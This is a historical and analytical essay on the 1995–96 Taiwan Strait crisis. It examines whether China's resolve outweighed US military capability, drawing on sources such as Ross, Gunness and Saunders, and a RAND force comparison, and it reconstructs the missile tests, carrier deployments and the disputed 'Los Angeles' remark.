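# Resolve against capability in the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis, and what it implies for AI rivalry

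## What was the dispute, and what does it mean for resolve to outweigh capability?

In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States, which had far stronger forces, sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. On one common reading, China, though weaker, got its way because it cared more about Taiwan than the United States did.

That reading combines the idea that China got its way with the idea that it did so because it cared more. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross 2000) reports that many scholars believe China's use of force pushed the Clinton administration into opposing independence for Taiwan. Ross disagrees, and argues that both governments achieved their goals. The idea that China cared more comes partly from the Chinese side. *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022) found that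 Chinese policymakers felt they had higher stakes and greater resolve, but did not fully understand how America's other interests and alliances in Asia would shape its decisions. The claim that resolve outweighed capability would fail if China was not weaker in the ways that mattered, did not get its way, did not care more, or succeeded for some other reason.

### Taiwan's position before 1995

The dispute dates from the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won and founded the People's Republic of China. The defeated government, the Republic of China under Chiang Kai-shek, retreated to Taiwan and continued to rule there. In January 1950 President Truman indicated that the United States would not try to stop the Communists from taking the island. Five months later the Korean War broke out, and he ordered the US Navy's Seventh Fleet to prevent any attack on Taiwan. The United States and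 the Republic of China signed a mutual defense treaty in 1954. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025), Washington continued to recognize the government in Taipei as the sole legal government of China for 29 years after its retreat.

Richard Nixon, who wanted Beijing's help against the Soviet Union, began to undo this arrangement. Between 1972 and 1982 the American and Chinese governments issued three joint communiqués. In the first, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait regard Taiwan as part of one China, said it did not challenge that position, and reaffirmed its interest in a peaceful settlement. In the second, issued in December 1978, it recognized the People's Republic as China's sole legal government but again only "acknowledged" the claim to Taiwan, without endorsing it. The defense treaty ended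 on January 1, 1980. In the third, issued in August 1982, Beijing described peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy, and Washington said that, with this in mind, it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan.

President Reagan had meanwhile sent Taipei what became known as the Six Assurances. He assured Taipei, among other things, that the United States had set no date for ending arms sales and had taken no position on sovereignty over the island. The assurances had less official standing in 1995 than they have now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026), American administrations have listed them among the guides to policy only since 2020.

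Congress had also passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which Dumbaugh (1998) reprints in full in *Taiwan*. The act set up unofficial relations with the island and provided for sales of defensive arms. It treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to the peace of the western Pacific and "of grave concern to the United States." If such a danger arises, the President must inform Congress, and the two together determine "appropriate action." Kulacki (2020), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Taiwan Strait*, observes that the act's drafters scrupulously avoided promising to fight and required only that the United States maintain the capacity to respond.

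Analysts use the term "strategic ambiguity" for this practice of deliberately not saying whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. Howard Lange, a US diplomat who worked on Taiwan affairs during the crisis, explained the reason for it in a 2000 interview for ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats. Washington had to signal that Taiwan was important without promising to defend it unconditionally, because people in Taiwan might take a guarantee as an invitation to declare independence. The policy also leaves both opponents and historians to guess how far the United States would go.

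By the early 1990s the bargain with Beijing was weakening. Lange pointed to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made China less useful to Washington, and to the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, after which sympathy in Congress and the press shifted toward Taiwan, which was becoming a democracy. In 1992 the first Bush administration sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Ross counts as a breach of the 1982 communiqué. In 1994 the Clinton administration raised the level of protocol for Taiwan's diplomats, and in 1995 it allowed Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to visit the United States. Chinese officials saw the visit as the latest step in a trend that could end in a declaration of independence, which they had threatened for decades to answer with force.

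### Capability, resolve and stakes

Capability here is the military or technical means a state can use, including the damage it can inflict or prevent. Resolve is how much loss or risk a state will accept rather than give way on an issue. Stakes are how much it could gain or lose from the outcome. High stakes are one source of resolve, but writers on the crisis often wrongly treat the two as the same thing.

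Suppose a supermarket chain and a family bakery both claim the alley between their buildings. The chain has more capability, since it has a legal department and can outspend the bakery many times over. But the baker has more resolve, because she takes her deliveries in the alley and would have to close without it, while the chain would gain only a few parking spaces. She may mortgage her house to fight the case, and the chain may settle to save itself a year of legal bills.

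Two complications in this example also apply to states. First, resolve can make up for weakness only where winning would require the stronger party to give up something it values. If the chain could win in court in an afternoon at little expense, the baker's determination would make no difference. Second, stakes alone do not determine resolve. A timid baker might give up even with her livelihood at risk, and the chain might fight hard for a worthless alley because the owners of forty neighboring shops are watching to see what it concedes. Ross thinks Washington was in roughly the chain's position in 1996, using force far more to protect its reputation among Asian governments than to defend any particular policy on Taiwan. If so, comparing how much each country cared about the island itself leaves out a good part of what the Americans had at stake.

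The kind of demand a state makes also matters. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an opponent from starting something. Compellence, which many writers call coercive diplomacy, uses a threat to make an opponent stop or reverse what it is already doing. Analysts usually think compellence is harder. The target of a deterrent threat only has to do nothing and can claim it never meant to act, whereas the target of a compellent threat has to change course in public, often giving up something it already holds, without knowing whether another demand will follow. The state making a compellent threat must also usually move first and keep up the pressure until the target complies.

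A weaker state that succeeded at compellence would therefore be better evidence for the power of resolve than one that succeeded only at deterrence. Whether China was attempting compellence or deterrence is open to dispute. Ross classes China's conduct as coercive diplomacy and the American response as deterrence, because China took the initiative and kept threatening force until it got concrete changes of policy. He concedes that the categories are hard to separate when a state wants another to discontinue a policy, and they are quite hard to separate here. Chinese officials believed that Washington was changing the terms, and much of what they wanted was for it to return to commitments it had already signed, which is a smaller demand than reversing settled policy and easier to grant.

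Nuclear weapons change the comparison again. A nuclear power can threaten enormous harm and expect little harm in return if its opponent lacks a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. The United States was in something like that position during the Taiwan crises of 1954–58, when China had no nuclear weapons. Kulacki recounts that President Eisenhower prepared to attack China with nuclear weapons and believed he could do so without much risk of Soviet retaliation.

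If an opponent is likely to have even a few warheads left after being attacked, the stronger state can still win the exchange but can no longer count on keeping its own cities. Additional warheads do little to change this. At best, superiority allows damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an opponent can do by destroying its weapons first or intercepting them. Because the stronger state could still lose cities, it matters how much it is willing to lose over the issue at hand.

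Kulacki's history is a reason not to overstate the importance of weapons, though. He argues from Chinese and Soviet archives that Mao's government was willing to suffer an American nuclear attack rather than give in to demands it found unacceptable, even when it could not itself retaliate. He also argues that the government never intended to invade Taiwan in those years, so the American threats may have deterred nothing.

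### The forces on each side

*The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (Heginbotham, Nixon et al., 2015), a RAND Corporation study, is the fullest public comparison of the two militaries. Its figures are for 1996, the year the crisis ended.

| 1996 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Active personnel | about 2.9 million | about 1.5 million |
| Aircraft carriers | none | 13 |
| Combat aircraft | more than 5,000 fighters and attack aircraft, nearly all of 1950s design | 2,485 Air Force fighters; Navy and Marine Corps aircraft come on top |
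| Landing capacity | limited | 39 large amphibious ships |
| Strategic warheads able to reach the other's homeland | 7 on land-based missiles; 12 more on one submarine, if it could get close enough | 7,646 |

China had more military personnel and aircraft, but neither advantage helped it much. Its fighters were based on the Soviet MiG-17, MiG-19 and MiG-21. Some of its bombers carried torpedoes or anti-ship missiles, but the rest of its bombers and attack aircraft had only unguided bombs. Only three of its 57 destroyers and frigates had surface-to-air missiles, and those were short-range. Heginbotham and colleagues add that the Chinese military could not locate the American carriers that came in 1996, much less attack them.

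The American totals cover the whole world, so they somewhat overstate the forces the United States usually kept in the region. *The Status of US, Russian, And Chinese Nuclear Forces in Northeast Asia* (Lockwood, 1994) put the usual American presence in the western Pacific and Indian Ocean at one or two carrier groups. Even so, the United States had an advantage in carriers there, because China had no carrier groups.

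China could still harm Taiwan. Lange thought it could not win a direct attack, mainly because it lacked the ships to land an army. But Taiwan depends on foreign trade, and China could easily threaten shipping by firing a few missiles near Taiwan's ports. A military too weak to cross a strait under fire can still frighten shippers and voters, which takes much less capability.

The nuclear row of the table is the most lopsided and the hardest to interpret. The American arsenal was shrinking after the Cold War. Lockwood counted 8,380 deployed strategic warheads in mid-1994, so the 1995 figure probably lies between his and RAND's. The seven Chinese land-based missiles were those that could reach the 48 contiguous states. Perhaps a dozen others could reach Alaska.

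Heginbotham and colleagues modeled a US attack meant to destroy this force before China could use it. They gave each warhead an 80 percent chance of working and required an 80 percent chance that every target in the attack would be destroyed. Because the chances multiply, an attacker needs about a 97 percent chance of destroying each of the seven missile silos to have an 80 percent chance of destroying them all. Two warheads per silo, even with perfect accuracy, leave a 4 percent chance that both malfunction (0.2 × 0.2), so the chance of destroying all seven silos is only about 75 percent (0.96⁷). A third warhead cuts the chance of failure at each silo to 0.8 percent and raises the chance of destroying all seven to about 95 percent (0.992⁷). The RAND team assigned three warheads to each silo and two to the submarine base, for a total of 23 out of 7,646 warheads.

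In the model, an average of four Chinese warheads survive when China's forces are at low alert and nine at high alert, all of them on the submarine. The RAND team points out that these averages are a little artificial, because the submarine is either at sea with its twelve missiles or in port with them. The submarine was noisy and unreliable, had reportedly never gone on a deterrent patrol, and would have had to come within about 1,700 kilometers of its target. China also appears to have stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. By these estimates, China did not have a dependable second-strike force.

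China may have had more missiles than RAND counted. Robert Walpole, a senior CIA analyst, said in September 1998 that China had about 20 of the same long-range type, most aimed at the United States, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Ballistic Missiles Update* (1999). The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, also gives a figure of about 20, compared with nearly 600 American ones. The difference from RAND's count may reflect new missiles built after 1996 or different estimates. By the same arithmetic, firing three warheads at each of 20 silos would still use less than 1 percent of the American arsenal, but the chance that at least one missile survived would rise from about 5 percent to about 15 percent, again assuming perfect accuracy.

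A fourth or fifth warhead per silo would lower that figure further. But the RAND model assumes that the Americans had found every missile, and adding warheads would not have made them any surer of that. An American president in 1996 could therefore have expected a first strike to succeed, but could not have ruled out losing a city if it failed.

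## What happened between May 1995 and March 1996?

### The Cornell visa

The crisis grew out of a lobbying campaign. Gunness and Saunders recount that in the summer of 1994 a research institute with money from Taiwan's ruling Nationalist Party signed a three-year, $4.5 million contract with Cassidy & Associates, a Washington lobbying firm. Lange told ADST that the firm's job was to get President Lee Teng-hui invited to speak at Cornell University, where he had earned a graduate degree, and then to get the American government's permission. The party bypassed Taiwan's foreign ministry, which advised against the plan. Lee wanted more international standing for Taiwan. He also faced the island's first direct presidential election in March 1996, and Lange thought the election could well have driven the lobbying.

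Cassidy presented the trip as a private visit by an alumnus, and asked why Communist China should decide who could enter the United States. Congress agreed and passed a nonbinding resolution urging the President to "promptly indicate" that Lee would be welcome (Congressional Record, 1995). The House passed it by 396 to 0 on May 2, and the Senate by 97 to 1 on May 9. The House figure comes from the roll call in ProPublica's *House Vote 304*; Ross gives 360 to 0.

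The administration had been telling Beijing that Lee would not come. In April Secretary of State Warren Christopher told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa would be "inconsistent" with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. Christopher also warned him that pressure in Congress was growing, but Gunness and Saunders found that Qian apparently neither noted the warning nor passed it on. By the time Clinton gave way on May 22, senior Chinese diplomats had already assured their leaders there would be no visa.

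Clinton could have refused the visa and left Congress to pass a binding law. Lange said that nobody seriously considered this, because it was risky and a political loser. American officials then played the decision down as a tactical change. According to Ross, who interviewed policy advisers in Beijing, Chinese leaders understood that Congress had forced the decision. This did not reassure them, because domestic pressure that had produced a visa despite a promise could also produce the next step toward recognizing Taiwan.

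Lee spoke at Cornell on June 9. He repeatedly used the phrase "Republic of China on Taiwan," where his predecessors had said only "Republic of China," and Beijing took this as a claim that there were two Chinas. Winston Lord, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, later said he had expected a nonpolitical speech and blamed Taiwan's representative in Washington. Lange called that expectation wishful thinking. He thought the words mattered less than a sitting president of Taiwan speaking on American soil.

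### The summer missiles and the October summit

China first responded diplomatically. It called off visits by its defense minister and other officials, recalled its ambassador, and suspended talks on human rights and arms proliferation. *Show of Force* (Scobell 1999) reports that the military thought these steps were weak. At an emergency meeting on Taiwan in mid-June, three officers, including the two most senior generals, pressed President Jiang Zemin and Qian for harsher action.

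Gunness and Saunders use a declassified Pentagon intelligence report to reconstruct what happened next. The military offered several options to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, which chose a missile exercise over more aggressive ones. The vote was reportedly not unanimous. The leaders knew that a war across the strait would bring heavy losses and probably fail. Missiles were one of the few ways China could apply pressure at short notice, and Scobell adds that they kept Chinese and Taiwanese forces from meeting. China's military weakness thus strongly influenced the kind of threat it made.

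On July 18 China announced the exercise, and within a week it had fired six DF-15 short-range ballistic missiles (export name M-9) into the sea 80 to 100 miles from Taiwan. Scobell dates the launches to July 21–23, two a day. Gunness and Saunders give July 21–24, and the *Chronology of recent events*, compiled by a Taiwanese advocacy group, gives July 22–24. All three count six missiles. The chronology also records that Taiwan's stock market fell 4.2 percent the day after the announcement, before China fired any missiles.

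Washington said only that the tests did not contribute to peace and stability. Ross's interviews with American officials explain why it said no more. They had come to see that the White House had helped cause the trouble by breaking its word, and they thought Beijing needed to vent its anger. They were also annoyed with Lee, and one official on the National Security Council wanted Taiwan to learn that its "actions have consequences."

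At a meeting in Brunei on August 1, Christopher gave Qian a confidential letter from Clinton to Jiang, which the Clinton Presidential Library has since declassified. In Ross's account, Clinton wrote that the United States opposed independence for Taiwan and did not support a two-Chinas policy or a seat for Taiwan in the United Nations. American presidents had given Beijing much the same private assurances since Nixon. Christopher added that future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be rare, but he would not rule them out.

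Chinese officials replied that they wanted "concrete actions," above all a fourth joint communiqué that committed the United States to opposing independence and dealt with future visits. A confidential letter could do little to restrain Lee or the next American president, but a public document might have. From August 15 to 25 China held a second exercise, with ships and aircraft firing live ammunition off its own coast, while Undersecretary of State Peter Tarnoff prepared to visit Beijing.

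In the American version of Tarnoff's visit, he repeated what Christopher had said. Qian wrote in his memoirs that Tarnoff offered firmer limits on visits, which basically satisfied China and led it to restore high-level contacts. Qian had reason to present a retreat as a success, and American officials had reason to deny making a concession. Events in September fit the American version better. The State Department ruled out any communiqué that dealt with Taiwan "in any way, shape, or form," and China faced what Ross calls a de facto ultimatum to drop the subject or go without a summit. On September 27 Qian, who by Ross's account had received no new concession on Taiwan, told Christopher that China would suspend its nuclear energy assistance to Iran.

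Clinton and Jiang met in New York on October 24. Jiang had wanted a state visit to Washington, with a banquet and military honors, but did not get one. Clinton again said that visits by Taiwan's leaders would be "unofficial, private, and rare." American officials left believing that the matter was closed and that Beijing knew it could get nothing more. But Ross's Chinese interviewees told him their government had only shelved the issue until it had more leverage. Gunness and Saunders suggest that people might remember the crisis as ending with this summit if China had not fired missiles again the following March.

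### The November exercises and Nye's answer

China then directed its pressure at Taiwan's voters, who were to elect a legislature on December 2. In November, 17,000 troops and 300 naval vessels staged a mock landing on Dongshan, an island off the mainland coast. According to Ross, the troops also attacked a model of Taiwan's largest airport. China announced that the exercise was aimed at Taiwan and referred to the command responsible by its wartime name.

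Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense, visited Beijing in mid-November to restart talks between the two militaries. A Chinese questioner asked him what the United States would do if the mainland attacked Taiwan. Nye replied that it would depend on the circumstances, and noted that in 1950 Washington had said it would stay out of Korea and then quickly reversed itself. Ross identifies the questioner as a think-tank analyst. SinoInsider's opinion article *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2019) attributes the question to military officers, but Ross's version is better grounded because he interviewed Nye.

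Strategic ambiguity prevented Nye from promising to defend Taiwan under all circumstances. With the Korean example, he still gave the Chinese a warning of sorts not to rely on American statements that the United States would stay out. SinoInsider argues that he should have made the promise, and that his vagueness invited a miscalculation.

American silence probably misled Beijing more than Nye's answer did. No senior official in Washington publicly criticized the November exercises. Gunness and Saunders found that the Chinese military appeared to conclude that the United States was unlikely to respond to the next round, and Scobell thinks Chinese leaders expected a token response at most. Ross adds that because the Americans seemed not to care, Chinese leaders also decided that their message had not gotten through and that the next exercise should be more provocative. They took the silence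 as a sign of American priorities, but much of it came from embarrassment over the visa and irritation with Lee.

The legislative election also encouraged Chinese leaders. Lee's party kept its majority by only two seats. According to a US naval intelligence report reprinted in Tsai and Li's *Chinese Exercise*, the party lost 16 seats, 14 of them to the New Party, which favored reunification. Beijing credited its exercises with this result. But the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party also gained seats, so the election was weaker evidence that the exercises had worked than Chinese leaders believed.

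### Was the Nimitz transit a signal?

On December 19 the *Nimitz* became the first American aircraft carrier to sail through the Taiwan Strait since Washington recognized Beijing in 1979. China had just finished rehearsing a landing. People have understandably taken the voyage for a quiet warning.

Ross, who interviewed Nye and Robert Suettinger, the National Security Council's director of Asian affairs, among others, concludes that the voyage was a detour around bad weather. The State Department and the council had considered whether the Navy was trying to send a message, but they raised no objection once the Pentagon persuaded them that it only wanted to avoid the weather. These are officials' own recollections, and an administration that had sent a secret warning might well have used the same excuse. But the Americans did not publicize the voyage and believed that Chinese leaders did not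 know about it, so it would have been of little use as a warning.

Taiwan's government told the press about the transit in late January, during the presidential campaign. The disclosure gave the transit a political meaning that the Navy apparently had not intended. Washington did send a signal on February 6, when the Pentagon announced that another naval vessel was passing through the strait and Defense Secretary William Perry expressed concern about China's troop movements.

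### The buildup to March

In January Jiang ordered the military to prepare large exercises for the weeks before Taiwan's presidential election on March 23. Chinese leaders expected Lee to win, but hoped the exercises would frighten supporters of independence and make him more cautious afterward. They had known since the previous summer that missiles might instead rally voters to him, but thought they had "too much at stake not to take a strong stand," in the words of the Pentagon intelligence report.

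Lee seemed unafraid. In February he said that Beijing disliked Taiwan's foreign trips and Taiwan disliked Beijing's exercises, and asked, "Shall we say that we have broken even?" Meanwhile, Washington approved visas for his vice president to pass through American cities, despite Chinese protests. By mid-February China had massed more than 100,000 troops in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan.

American and Taiwanese intelligence agencies concluded that China was planning a show of force, not an attack. They relied heavily on evidence that China lacked the means to invade. Taiwan also had two well-placed spies in the Chinese military's logistics department, who supplied the exercise plans and the political guidance behind them. One senior intelligence officer in Washington dissented, thinking that China might try to close Taiwan's ports.

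The CIA set up a special task force in January 1996, partly because Chas Freeman, a former US official, had returned from Beijing the previous fall with warnings of an attack. In late February General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Clinton on responses to various levels of Chinese aggression, up to the possible use of nuclear weapons. Several participants remember Clinton saying they had to do all they could to avoid that.

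### March 1996

Washington was 13 hours behind Beijing and Taipei, which explains some of the conflicting dates in histories of the crisis. The table gives each event's local date.

| March 1996 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | China announces missile tests near Taiwan's two main ports |
| 8 | China fires three missiles; it is still March 7 in Washington, where Vice Foreign Minister Liu Huaqiu meets American leaders that evening |
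| 9 | China announces live-fire air and naval exercises for March 12–20 |
| 9 or 10 | American leaders choose to send two carrier groups |
| 11 | American and Taiwanese officials meet secretly in New York |
| 13 | China fires a fourth missile |
| 18–25 | China holds a landing exercise, which bad weather cuts short |
| 23 | Taiwan elects its president |

The new target zones were much closer to Taiwan than the July zones. Naval intelligence measured one at 19 nautical miles from the northern port of Keelung and the other at 30 from the southern port of Kaohsiung. According to Ross, Chinese leaders had studied the matter and decided that missiles landing farther away would have no effect. The tests did not stop ships from entering or leaving the ports.

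Accounts agree that China fired four missiles in March but differ on the dates. American sources date the last to March 13, while an official Chinese biography of General Zhang Wannian, who helped direct the exercises, dates two to March 8 and two to March 11. Scobell and the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021) report that one missile flew over Taipei or its outskirts.

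Liu's visit had been arranged before the launches so that he could talk with Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser. Scobell thinks Beijing sent him to make sure the Americans knew that no attack was coming. Liu assured his hosts of this over dinner, but China had fired its missiles only hours earlier, and they were not sure whether to believe him. Christopher and Perry had joined the meal to strengthen the American message. Perry told Liu that missiles "bracketing Taiwan" were reckless, and that the United States had more than enough military power to protect its interests in the region.

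After the dinner Perry decided that words were not enough and proposed sending a carrier group through the strait. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council wanted something less provocative, and Shalikashvili wanted to keep the ships farther from China's coastal weapons. Perry, Lake, Christopher, Shalikashvili and the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, settled on sending two carrier groups, a stronger gesture than one, but keeping both out of the strait, which was less dangerous.

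Ross and the Global Taiwan Institute date the decision to Sunday, March 10. Gunness and Saunders say that the meeting took place on March 9, that Clinton approved the plan later that day, and that the *Nimitz*'s sailing was announced on March 10. Gunness and Saunders are probably right. A US Navy photograph shows a fighter taking off from the other carrier, the *Independence*, east of Taiwan on March 10, a day that began in Taiwan when it was late morning on March 9 in Washington. The photograph isn't conclusive, because the *Independence* was already in the region. Ross says it came from Okinawa, while Gunness and Saunders say it came from a port visit in the Philippines.

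The Americans feared that if they did nothing, Beijing would go further the next time, and they also wanted to protect their reputation in Asia. More than 100 journalists sailed on the *Independence*, and some broadcast from the ship. Douglas Porch, in the *Naval War College Review* in 1999, called the deployment the most significant naval display in the area since the 1950s. Beijing had apparently expected one carrier group at most and was surprised by the second. Qian said the United States was the reckless one, and his ministry warned that Taiwan's leaders might take the ships as support for independence.

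Popular accounts often place the carriers in the strait itself, as Focus Taiwan (2026) did in its coverage of the election's thirtieth anniversary. Lange corrected this mistake in his interview but made another, saying that China had ended its missile tests before the carriers set out. In fact China fired the fourth missile a few days after the decision to send them. The carriers did not make China call off its program, and on March 15 it announced the landing exercise, to take place within ten nautical miles of islands that Taiwan held.

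### Restraint on all sides

The carriers may have made China cut its missile tests short. Suettinger told Ross that China apparently did not carry out two planned tests, and the journalist Patrick Tyler reported that it had readied more than a dozen missiles. Ross suggests that the earlier launches had already served their purpose or that the carriers had made Beijing more cautious, but he does not choose between these explanations. He adds that the missing tests would have been the most provocative, because the missiles would have had to fly over Taiwan to reach a zone on its eastern side. That detail is doubtful, because the naval intelligence report lists only the two zones near the ports. A missile may also have passed over Taipei on March 8, in which case flying one over Taiwan would not have been new.

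The American display was also milder than it looked. The *Nimitz* had to come from the Persian Gulf, with orders to sail at a deliberate pace. It got no closer than the waters near the Philippines, so only one of the two groups operated off Taiwan. Ross's Chinese interviewees said that their leaders knew the *Nimitz* was sailing slowly. After the first launches, Beijing repeated through several diplomatic channels that it did not intend to attack. Each government was trying to look determined in public while letting the other know that it did not want a fight. March 1996 is a poor test of how much risk either would have accepted, because both took care to keep the risk small.

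Taiwan's military worried that China would seize one of the small islands Taiwan held close to the mainland, a danger the Americans largely overlooked. At one point, Taiwanese analysts believed they had specific intelligence that China planned to take one of them, Dongju. American analysts agreed that China could take such an island overnight but thought it unlikely to try. Taiwanese officials believed they would have to fight for such an island and perhaps counterattack, which could have started a war that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted.

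Taiwan took precautions against starting a conflict by accident. Troops on the islands avoided practicing with heavy artillery, in case a stray shell caused a misunderstanding. According to one of the people Gunness and Saunders interviewed, Taiwan's air force stopped encrypting some of its radio traffic so that the Chinese could hear that it was ready to respond. When a Taiwanese general came to Washington to explain his forces' rules for opening fire, the deputy secretary of defense told him not to fire the first shot.

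On March 11 Tarnoff and Sandy Berger, Lake's deputy, met the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, Ding Mou-shih, in a New York hotel. Lange, who was present, recalled that Berger explained the carrier deployment and then said firmly that the confrontation was largely a result of the Cornell visit. Berger also asked Taiwan to cancel its own exercises and to stop going around the administration to Congress. Ding agreed to delay the exercises and asked the Americans to keep a carrier nearby after China's exercises ended. The administration was therefore shielding Taiwan from China while also restraining Taiwan. One American told Gunness and Saunders that the Chinese embassy had learned the reason for the meeting and did not complain.

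Bad weather reduced the final landing exercise to small rehearsals and kept Jiang from coming to watch. On March 23, more than 76 percent of Taiwan's voters turned out, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office (2026). Lee won 54 percent of the vote according to Gunness and Saunders and Taiwan News (2026), or 52 percent according to Ross. The Democratic Progressive candidate, Peng Ming-min, won 21 percent, and the candidate closest to Beijing's position won 15 percent.

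Beijing credited its exercises with Peng's poor showing, according to the naval intelligence report. Many other observers thought China's attacks on Lee had increased his vote, and Ross thinks the carriers probably helped him too. Both effects are possible, since voters frightened away from Peng by the missiles could have gone to Lee. Washington had still made no public concession on Taiwan's status. The statements Beijing counts as gains came in 1997 and 1998. After the election, Chinese troops went back to their bases and the *Nimitz* returned to the Persian Gulf.

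## Did China make a nuclear threat?

The best-known remark of the crisis comes from a private argument in October 1995, five months before the United States sent its carriers. A Chinese officer told Chas Freeman, a former assistant secretary of defense, that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. Many people have taken this as a threat to destroy Los Angeles if the United States defended Taiwan. In Freeman's later, fuller account, the officer said only that China could now retaliate against a nuclear attack, so Washington could no longer threaten it with nuclear weapons as it had in the 1950s.

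If the officer was threatening Los Angeles, he was trying to make up for China's weak navy with a willingness to risk nuclear war. If he meant only that China would retaliate against a nuclear attack, his claim was much more modest and left the United States free to intervene with conventional forces.

### From Beijing to the White House

Arms Control Wonk's *Gertz and Xiong* (2005), a blog post by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes Freeman's account of the conversation. Freeman and several Chinese officers argued for five hours over exercises in the Taiwan Strait, which had been authorized by the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. Freeman said the exercises would provoke an American military response, and the officers disagreed. One of them made the remark toward the end, when tempers were high. According to Scobell, the military set up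 a headquarters in Beijing in mid-October to direct operations aimed at Taiwan, so they were discussing a real prospect.

Freeman had never named the officer when Lewis wrote. The officer is usually identified as Lieutenant General Xiong Guangkai. That name comes from Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post*, who reported in June 1998 that government analysts had concluded Xiong was the speaker. Xiong was a senior member of the General Staff and had run its intelligence bureau. According to Scobell, he was normally the only military officer on the small committee of party leaders that made policy on Taiwan. If the analysts were right, the speaker knew well how China's leaders thought about Taiwan.

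Lewis believes American journalists inflated Xiong's importance because of the remark. He notes that when Hu Jintao came to power, Xiong was elected only as an alternate member of the party's Central Committee, and ranked 148th of 158. But a general can be unpopular in the party at large and still have a say on Taiwan. The greater weakness is that the identification rests on the judgment of unnamed analysts.

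Freeman took the remark to the White House on January 4, 1996, at a meeting that Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, had called with China specialists from outside the government. Patrick Tyler described the meeting in the *New York Times* later that month, and Senator Paul Simon (1996), in *China Threatens Taiwan*, reprinted the article in the Congressional Record. Freeman mainly reported that the Chinese military had prepared to hit Taiwan with one conventional missile strike a day for 30 days. He said it had already picked the targets and was waiting for a decision by the Politburo. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist who often met Chinese officers, had passed similar warnings to the administration.

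Freeman then quoted the words about Los Angeles. Some of the participants described the scene to Tyler, and Freeman confirmed the gist by telephone. Tyler was reporting what people remembered Freeman saying about what an officer had told him about ten weeks earlier. The later statement is Freeman's own account, but he gave it longer after the conversation with the officer.

| | Tyler, January 1996 | Gellman, June 1998 | Freeman, in Arms Control Wonk |
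|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | a Chinese official | Xiong, according to government analysts | one of several officers |
| The 1950s | no reference | the United States threatened China three times, when China could not hit back | the United States had "strategic leverage" because China could not hit back |
| China's position now | no reference | China can hit back | China can hit back if the United States strikes it |
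| Conclusion | China can attack Taiwan without fear of American intervention | the United States will not threaten China again | the United States will not make nuclear threats |
| Comparison | Los Angeles and Taiwan | Los Angeles and Taipei | Los Angeles and Taipei |

Later writers have changed the date as well as the wording. SinoInsider places the remark in the weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, as a general's warning against an American response to the new missile firings. That date makes the remark look like part of the March 1996 confrontation, to which Clinton responded by sending aircraft carriers. But the remark was made in October 1995, when nobody in Washington had yet proposed sending any.

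### A threat, or an answer to one?

In Tyler's version, fear for Los Angeles would keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. That amounts to a threat to use nuclear weapons first, because an American intervention would almost certainly have begun with conventional weapons. In Freeman's later version, China would use nuclear weapons only after an American nuclear attack. Freeman stressed that the officer was speaking "in a deterrent context" and that what he said was consistent with no first use, China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Freeman also complained that the *Times* had garbled the remark.

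But Tyler's article matched what Freeman was saying at the time. According to people at the January meeting, Freeman called the remark an indirect threat to use nuclear weapons against the United States. He also told Tyler that some people in Beijing "may be prepared to engage in nuclear blackmail" to stop the Americans from obstructing Chinese forces, and the word "blackmail" suggests more than a promise to retaliate.

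Freeman may have had other conversations in mind. He told Tyler that he had relayed a number of warnings in recent months from more than one senior Chinese figure, and he could have inferred a danger of blackmail from them as a whole. He may also have chosen his emphasis to suit the circumstances. In January 1996 he wanted the White House to take the risk of war seriously, while by 2005 American hawks were using the remark as proof that China was reckless.

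Freeman's later wording is probably closer to what the officer said. It explains why the officer would have mentioned Los Angeles in an argument about exercises near Taiwan, and Gellman published much the same words in 1998, so Freeman did not invent the reference to the 1950s years later to make the remark sound milder. But Gellman's version is not independent confirmation, since every version depends on Freeman.

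Even on the deterrent reading, the remark was not harmless. It was the officers' final point in arguing that the United States would not respond militarily at all. But even if China's missiles had ruled out American nuclear threats, the United States could still have sent its navy, which was far stronger than China's and needed no nuclear threats to back it up. The argument also needed the premise that a conventional war might turn nuclear and that Americans would not run that risk for Taiwan. The officer may have meant his listener to supply that premise, as Freeman apparently did when he spoke at the White House.

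### "Millions of men" and "entire cities"

Freeman also told Tyler that senior Chinese had said their country would sacrifice "millions of men" and "entire cities" to keep China united, and that the United States would not make comparable sacrifices. This is a plain argument from resolve. The speakers accepted that China would suffer terribly but claimed it would prevail because it could bear more than the United States, without claiming that it had better forces.

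Such statements are easy to make, and a bluffing government would make them too. Scobell notes that the Chinese military's most threatening language came in the months before March 1996. If the officers had only been venting, he reasons, it would have come in the summer of 1995, just after Lee Teng-hui's speech at Cornell. He concludes that much of it was deliberate and well rehearsed. The officers expected harsh words to make the exercises more effective, and they saw little danger in using them because they did not think the exercises would lead to fighting. On this view, the talk of lost cities is good evidence of what China wanted Americans to believe but much weaker evidence of what its leaders would have accepted.

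In 1995, China's leaders had acted more cautiously than these words suggest by choosing missile tests over riskier options. But the claim had a precedent. Mao called the atomic bomb "a paper tiger" in a 1946 interview, and if Kulacki is right, his government would later have suffered a nuclear attack rather than give in. Whether Jiang Zemin's government would have done the same is unknown, since unlike Mao's it had a booming economy to lose.

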